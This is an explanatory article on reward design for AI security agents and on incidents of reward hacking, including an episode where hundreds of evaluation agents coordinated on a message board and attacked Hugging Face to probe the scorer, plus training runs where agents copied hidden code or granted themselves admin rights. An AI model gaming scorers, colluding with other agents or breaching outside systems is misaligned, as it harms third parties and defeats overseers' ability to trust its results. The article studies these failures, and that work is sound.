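With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success, and fewer than 8% contain the mix of successes and failures that makes a group useful for training. At a success rate of 30%, about 94% of groups contain both. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

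Larger groups reduce the problem but require more computing. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a success, but it uses eight times as much computing as a group of eight. The average number of attempts needed for each useful group rises from about 104 to about 135.

### Rewards for the right format

Designers often add a small bonus for following instructions, such as giving the answer in a set format. The table shows how a format bonus of 0.1 affects two groups of eight attempts when the reward for a solution is 1. Half the attempts in each group follow the format.

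| Group | Attempt | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No success | 4 in the right format | 0.1 | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| No success | 4 in the wrong format | 0 | −0.05 | −1.00 |
| One success | 1 solved, right format | 1.1 | +0.93 | +2.62 |
| One success | 3 failed, right format | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| One success | 4 failed, wrong format | 0 | −0.18 | −0.50 |

In the group without a success, the attempts' rewards differ only because of format, so format is all the model can learn. Making the bonus small does not prevent this. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of its size, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1 if the bonus were 0.001. With a 1% success rate, 92% of groups have no success. Once all eight attempts in such a group follow the format, the advantages return to zero, and the model is no better at the task.

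In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on automatically generated puzzles about breaking weak cryptography. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles and could run code up to four times per attempt. A correct flag earned a reward of 1.0, the right answer format 0.1, a valid request to run code 0.2, and code that ran without an error 0.5.

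In initial experiments, hard puzzles damaged training. The models settled early on rewards for format and syntax, which Muzsai and colleagues call superficial, and stopped pursuing solutions. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, but the reward values make the outcome easy to understand. A model that runs some trivial code and then gives a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.8 every time. A model that tries to solve the puzzles, always uses the right format and valid requests, and succeeds 10% of the time would average only 0.65 if half its programs crashed. It would have to solve more than 25% of the puzzles to overtake the first model. Every correct answer earns more than any wrong one, but a useless policy can still earn more on average than a useful one, which makes the reward hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

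The researchers responded by training only on easy puzzles. They also subtracted points when the model made up its code's output instead of running the code, or submitted an invented flag before doing any work.

On the easy puzzles, the share of successful attempts rose from 10% to 30%. If every puzzle had been equally difficult, 57% of groups would have contained both successes and failures at the start of training and 94% at the end. Answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within the first 50 of some 250 steps. The rate of running code without errors rose from 39% to 56%, with most of the gain in the first 30 steps. Solutions increased gradually throughout training and, at the listed reward values, account for about three fifths of the total increase in reward.

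After training, the share of unseen easy puzzles that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. Muzsai and colleagues also tried giving hints throughout training or for its first 130 steps, a form of curriculum learning, which researchers have also used in defence gyms. Hints raised rewards during training and slightly increased the share of puzzles solved at least once. But the model trained without hints solved far more of the puzzles in a majority of its eight attempts, so they recommend leaving hints out.

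### A reward for every valid command

Kong and colleagues trained their agent in two stages. The first used more than 500 published accounts of how experts had solved practice challenges, divided into about 14,000 steps. At each step, the model proposed a thought and a command. It received a reward of up to 0.6 for following the format, 0.2 for the right step number and 1.0 for matching the expert's command exactly, with partial credit for a similar command. They call this offline reinforcement learning, but it works much like imitation, because the reward measures resemblance to the expert and no command is run.

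In the second stage, the agent worked on capture-the-flag challenges in a sandbox. It earned 1.0 for capturing the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for each failed command and 0.2 for ending the episode with a wrong flag. The training algorithm added up these rewards and penalties and compared the totals within each group.

Ten successful commands are therefore worth as much as the flag. If an episode allows 15 commands, an agent that runs 15 harmless ones and never finds the flag earns 1.5, while an agent that finds it on the fifth command earns 1.4. An agent that already knows the flag earns the most by using all its other commands before submitting it. If no attempt in a group finds the flag, the one with the most valid commands ranks highest. Potential-based shaping would avoid this incentive to run extra commands.

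The trained agent still did well for an open model at the time. It solved eight of the 33 penetration-testing tasks in AutoPenBench (24.2%) and six of the 40 tasks in Cybench (15.0%) when it had no guidance. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on AutoPenBench, solving nine tasks in Kong and colleagues' preliminary test, so the rankings depend on one or two tasks.

Kong and colleagues report that both stages were critical. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites their work as evidence that verifiable rewards produce the strongest gains in this field, since removing the second stage substantially reduced performance. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because the survey also reports that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, completed 72.7% of AutoPenBench after training only on 1,000 expert accounts, three times the score of Pentest-R1. The models and set-ups differ, so this does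 not prove that imitation is better, but it shows that imitation alone can achieve a high score.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

The usual argument for starting with imitation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds, and copying successful examples can raise the success rate until most groups of attempts contain a success. The idea predates language-model agents. *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Zennaro and Erdődi, 2020) found that prior knowledge, including examples to imitate, made simplified challenges easier for agents that had to discover the structure of each problem. *GAIL-PT* supplemented NASim's own reward with one for acting like an expert.

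*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the two steps together. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux test machine and has to gain administrator rights. It succeeds if it obtains a random secret from a file that only an administrator can read. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, which is small enough for a single consumer graphics card, on automatically generated machines. They kept the names, passwords and file locations of the final test out of the training data.

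In the imitation step, the small model learned from 2,000 of a larger model's successful attempts at the training tasks. The researchers varied what the larger model knew and how much of its reasoning they kept. They tested each version of the small model 500 times on machines generated from values that did not occur in training.

| Reasoning kept | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not see the solution |
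|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short summary | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best teacher was one that had to find the solution itself. A teacher that already knows the answer takes steps it couldn't have worked out from the screen, and a student without the answer can't learn when to take them. The unaided teacher's attempts also show how to recover from dead ends, which the student will need to do.

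On the final test of 12 machines, with ten attempts at each, the untrained model succeeded within 20 rounds in 40.8% of attempts. (A round is one model response plus the commands it issues.) The success rate rose to 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning, so imitation produced most of the gain. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger commercial model, succeeded in every attempt within 20 rounds, but with a limit of five rounds, the small trained model succeeded more often (78.3% versus 66.7%).

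These figures don't prove that reinforcement learning needed the imitation step. If every task were equally hard, an average success rate of 41% would mean that nearly all groups of eight contained both successes and failures. But difficulty varies, and on a task that the model never solves, every group contains only failures. Normann and colleagues started all their reinforcement learning from the imitation model, so the experiment doesn't show how far the untrained model would have got without the imitation step.

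The results for individual machines fit the argument better than the averages do. After imitation, the model solved one machine in five of ten attempts and another in four of ten, and reinforcement learning raised both to ten. On a third machine, successes rose from zero to two, and the other eight attempts were the only failures left after reinforcement learning. The researchers had deliberately left this machine's kind of weakness out of the training tasks for both steps.

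### Bonuses for efficiency

Normann and colleagues also compared four rewards, all paid at the end of the episode. The basic reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Two bonuses apply only to successful attempts:

$$R_{\text{round}} = 1 - \frac{H}{20}, \qquad R_{\text{cost}} = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{C}{540}\right)$$

$H$ is the number of rounds the agent took, and $C$ is the number of seconds the model and its commands ran. Neither bonus can fall below zero. An attempt that succeeds in round 5 after 135 seconds earns a round bonus of 0.75 and a cost bonus of 0.075. Every version also subtracts 0.05, at most once per episode, if the system cannot execute a response. The lowest possible reward for a success is 0.95 and the highest for a failure is −1, so correct formatting cannot make up for failing.

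The researchers also did not divide by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail and one contains an invalid response, that attempt scores 0.04 below the group's average, so the model learns a little about valid responses. Dividing by the standard deviation would make that attempt's advantage −2.65, the same magnitude as the advantage of a lone success among seven failures.

The next table gives percentage success rates on held-out machines, from 100 attempts at each stage of training. The researchers tested each model every 100 training steps and selected its best version. The last column gives the result at the end of training.

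| Reward | Best version (step) | Within 5 rounds | Within 20 rounds | Within 60 rounds | Within 20 rounds, at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 200 | 50 | 88 | 90 | 83 |
| Outcome and round bonus | 400 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Outcome and cost bonus | 300 | 67 | 90 | 92 | 87 |
| Outcome and both bonuses | 200 | 63 | 87 | 87 | 79 |

The four rewards' best success rates within 20 rounds are too close to tell apart, since each has a margin of error of about six points. The plain outcome reward alone raised success from 76% after imitation to 88%. The bonuses had more effect on speed, and the round bonus raised the rate of success within five rounds from 50% to 80%.

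With longer training, success on held-out machines fell under every reward while success on the training machines stayed high, a sign of overfitting. Held-out success fell most with the round bonus alone, from 90% to 75%. Normann and colleagues noticed that agents trained with a round bonus often tried familiar solutions in the first round, before looking for evidence that they applied. This saves rounds on machines like those in training but wastes them on unfamiliar ones. A round can also contain several commands, so the agent can use fewer rounds without doing less work. The cost bonus counts the time for each command separately.

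Group comparisons may explain why the habit grows during training. About 11% of groups of eight attempts contain only successes when the model succeeds 76% of the time, and about 66% do when it succeeds 95% of the time. Every attempt in these groups gets the same outcome reward, so with a round bonus the model learns only to finish in fewer rounds. The format bonus has a similar effect in groups where every attempt fails, because it is the only reward that differs between attempts. Normann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

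The evidence against the round bonus is suggestive but weak. The gap between 83% and 75% at the end of training could be chance. Pooling the results for the two rewards with a round bonus and comparing them with the pooled results for the other two gives the same eight-point gap, which is barely statistically significant. The researchers appear to have trained only one model per reward, so the test covers variation between attempts but not between training runs. They also tuned neither bonus. The round bonus was worth up to 1 point and the cost bonus only up to 0.1, so any harm may have come from the bonus's size rather than its type.

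### Checking individual steps

All four rewards arrive at the end of the episode. Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate progress, which could make it easier to tell useful commands from useless ones, but they had no reliable way to check progress across different kinds of task. Instead, they relied on the imitation examples to teach individual steps.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) tries step-level rewards for general-purpose agents that write and run commands. Part of its reward depends on a language model that judges whether the agent followed a good procedure, such as repeatedly fixing a fault and testing again. Checking this is difficult because an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

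The remedy is to check every command a second time, using fixed rules against patterns such as immediate repetition or commands that do nothing. A command that breaks a rule loses 1 point, and any other command earns 0. Because the check never adds points, an agent cannot accumulate them by issuing acceptable commands, as it could with the 0.1 for each valid command in *Pentest-R1*. But an agent can avoid every penalty by doing very little. When all the attempts in a group fail and their other rewards are equal, the rule check is again the only signal, and the attempt that broke the fewest rules scores highest.

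## Incidents in which agents pursued the score

A program that checks for a secret string doesn't detect how the agent obtained it. The small language models in the training studies had few ways to exploit this, and their shortcuts were mostly harmless, such as running trivial code to collect a bonus, but more capable models have more options. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports early evidence from simulations that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, often scoring higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

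### How the treatment of cheating changes a result

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

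METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

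| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both use the same attempts by the same model. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. On those tasks, whether the model appears to fail or succeed depends entirely on the scoring rule.

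METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's results show how much a score can overstate ability when the scorer accepts cheating. A training reward with the same weakness would also reinforce the cheating. METR did not train the model, so the results don't show which rewards taught it to cheat.

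### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified software vulnerability to recover a flag. During the tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written.

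METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

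OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of them were on the board. But over 90% of a group of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

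The two percentages are hard to reconcile. If 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, but models have produced correct answers to all but 22%, then models must have reached the correct answer some other way on between about 70 and 160 tasks, or the creators' estimate may be too high. Neither OpenAI nor METR makes this comparison, but it is a reason to check how models obtained their correct answers.

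### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flags without completing the tasks. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so it would have given full marks to an agent that submitted one of these.

The agents didn't know this. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine their transcripts for the intended method. The task instructions also warned that any other method would fail. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to make a flag look honestly obtained or to learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so some may have used a reconstructed flag anyway.

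METR used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
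| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions and describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

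The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since most agents gave both reasons and METR found the two hard to separate. An agent might have sought another agent's records either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had graded it. But the emphasis matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer, particularly on tasks that had no solution.

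METR had little time to check these classifications, and the AI agents that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't run new tests on the main research model, so they couldn't check whether it would behave the same way with different instructions.

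### What OpenAI's training rewarded

OpenAI was testing the agents in July, not training them, so the ExploitGym score was not a training reward. Training rewards could have contributed to the attack only through behaviour the models had learned earlier. METR's investigation did not cover how that behaviour arose in training, so the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs.

OpenAI found cases in which cheating had earned a positive reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a fault that gave it access to the original, copied the code and submitted it. The submission passed the check, and training reinforced this behavior.

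Another agent had to post a message with a specified time on a test website that offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the test machine and changed the time directly. It too received a positive reward. Unlike the copied library, this solution met the request as written, and the task was partly at fault because there was no permitted way to complete it.

Neither agent needed a badly chosen bonus for intermediate steps to pursue the score. Rewarding only the outcome avoids the problem in *Pentest-R1*, where ten trivial commands earned as much reward as the flag. But it gives the same reward for every route to the checked result, so an agent gets as much for copying a library as for writing one.

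OpenAI also used its models' written reasoning to measure how often such behaviour occurred during training. Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of the runs behind the main research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment outside the task. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during that model's training, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

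OpenAI attributes the communication partly to a tool that lets its models work together. Training with the tool rewarded cooperation, and OpenAI believes the models carried the habit over to situations without the tool. The main research model had also trained while agents were already using an improvised message board. The board began in May, when an agent asked others for a file it needed for its task but couldn't reach.

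These trends are consistent with rewards having reinforced the behaviour. However, models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more loopholes even if it is no more likely to look for them. A graph of one training run cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Impossible tasks are especially harmful in training because an agent can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail provides no learning signal, but if one attempt cheats undetected, the algorithm reinforces it like a real success.

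OpenAI acknowledges that training on such a large scale makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Separating acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones is also difficult, because developers often want a model to find efficient shortcuts.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the July test was scored. They found that an agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report based on a Fortune article of 16 October 2026. Knox thinks this is probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

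The incentive is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the chance that cheating goes undetected. If a pass is worth 1 and any failure 0, cheating on an impossible task has an expected score of $q$, while admitting failure has a score of 0. If the designer subtracts $k$ points for detected cheating, the expected score becomes

$$q - (1-q)\,k$$

Honesty is then the better choice only if the penalty $k$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of cheating that goes undetected. The penalty has to exceed 1 point, the full value of a pass, when half of all cheating goes undetected, and 9 points when 90% does.

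In training, such a penalty also rewards the model for cheating in ways the detector misses. In its June evaluation, METR supports OpenAI's practice of not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since doing so would pressure them to conceal their intentions. It also warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to evade detection.

The designer could instead give a model a small reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The model could then score honestly, but it might give up on tasks that are merely hard. The designer would therefore need some tasks with known answers to check its reports.

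### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might cheat only on similar tasks, or this narrow training might also lead to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an experiment on this question. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises its design. The researchers combined training on synthetic documents, which are texts produced to give a model certain information, with reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own model training. The resulting misalignment was strong and consistent.

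*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* itself reports a different result for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments. But it did not become more broadly misaligned, and its learned behavior generalized little beyond seeking success or reward where this was fairly easy.

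The synthetic documents might explain the difference, because they can change how a model interprets what it is learning. Training on text alone can have broad effects. In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, models trained to imitate insecure code also gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved. But the two reward-hacking experiments probably also differed in their models and environments, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the documents.

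Financiarul describes an Anthropic test that is closer to the July incident. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and the model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. The test is better evidence than an incident that rewarding loopholes causes later rule-breaking, because the researchers chose which behaviour to reward and then looked for a change. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model attacked such systems before and after the training, but the news report doesn't include those rates.

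The July agents mostly behaved as if they cared only about the score. METR found that they often tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but saw only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by people. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

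### From an incident to its cause

In the July incident, capable agents attacked an outside company while pursuing a score. The incident doesn't establish that an outcome-only reward caused the attack, because other conditions were also present. The agents had impossible tasks, large budgets and a way to communicate, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the message board.

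After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. Training rewards can't explain that difference, because only the instructions and software changed, but the rewards may still have created the tendency that the customer setup suppresses.

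Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* cites an earlier study, from 2025, in which METR found that telling a model not to cheat had a negligible effect. This may not conflict with OpenAI's finding, since OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure and changed the surrounding software as well as the instructions. A model might stop attacking other systems but continue to cheat within its own.

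Some of the agents' behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that each was maximising its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempts so that the others could learn about the scorer. Many had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to fail them anyway or had almost used up their budgets, but one agreed to end its run early with a very large budget remaining. OpenAI's training in cooperation may explain this better than a reward for individual success.

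Collections of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is without a count of the agents that ran without incident. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, 16 of which the researchers involved documented for the first time. They checked the accounts for accuracy but chose them for being surprising. Financiarul reports that Fortune counts the July attack among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

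The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's August report, although METR states that the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. OpenAI's own account describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That description suits the company, but the account also discloses rewarded cheating that outsiders could not have found.

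The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. OpenAI plans to reduce the exploitation of faulty scorers, intervene in training when misbehaviour passes set limits, and add rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour. Its August report gives no results for these changes.

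A developer could test the role of rewards directly by training three copies of one model from the same starting point. One would train on the faulty tasks, another with the loopholes closed, and the third without the impossible tasks. All three would then attempt the same isolated security test with identical instructions. If the copy trained on faulty tasks attacked systems outside its assignment much more often than the others, that would be strong evidence that rewarded cheating had contributed to the behavior.
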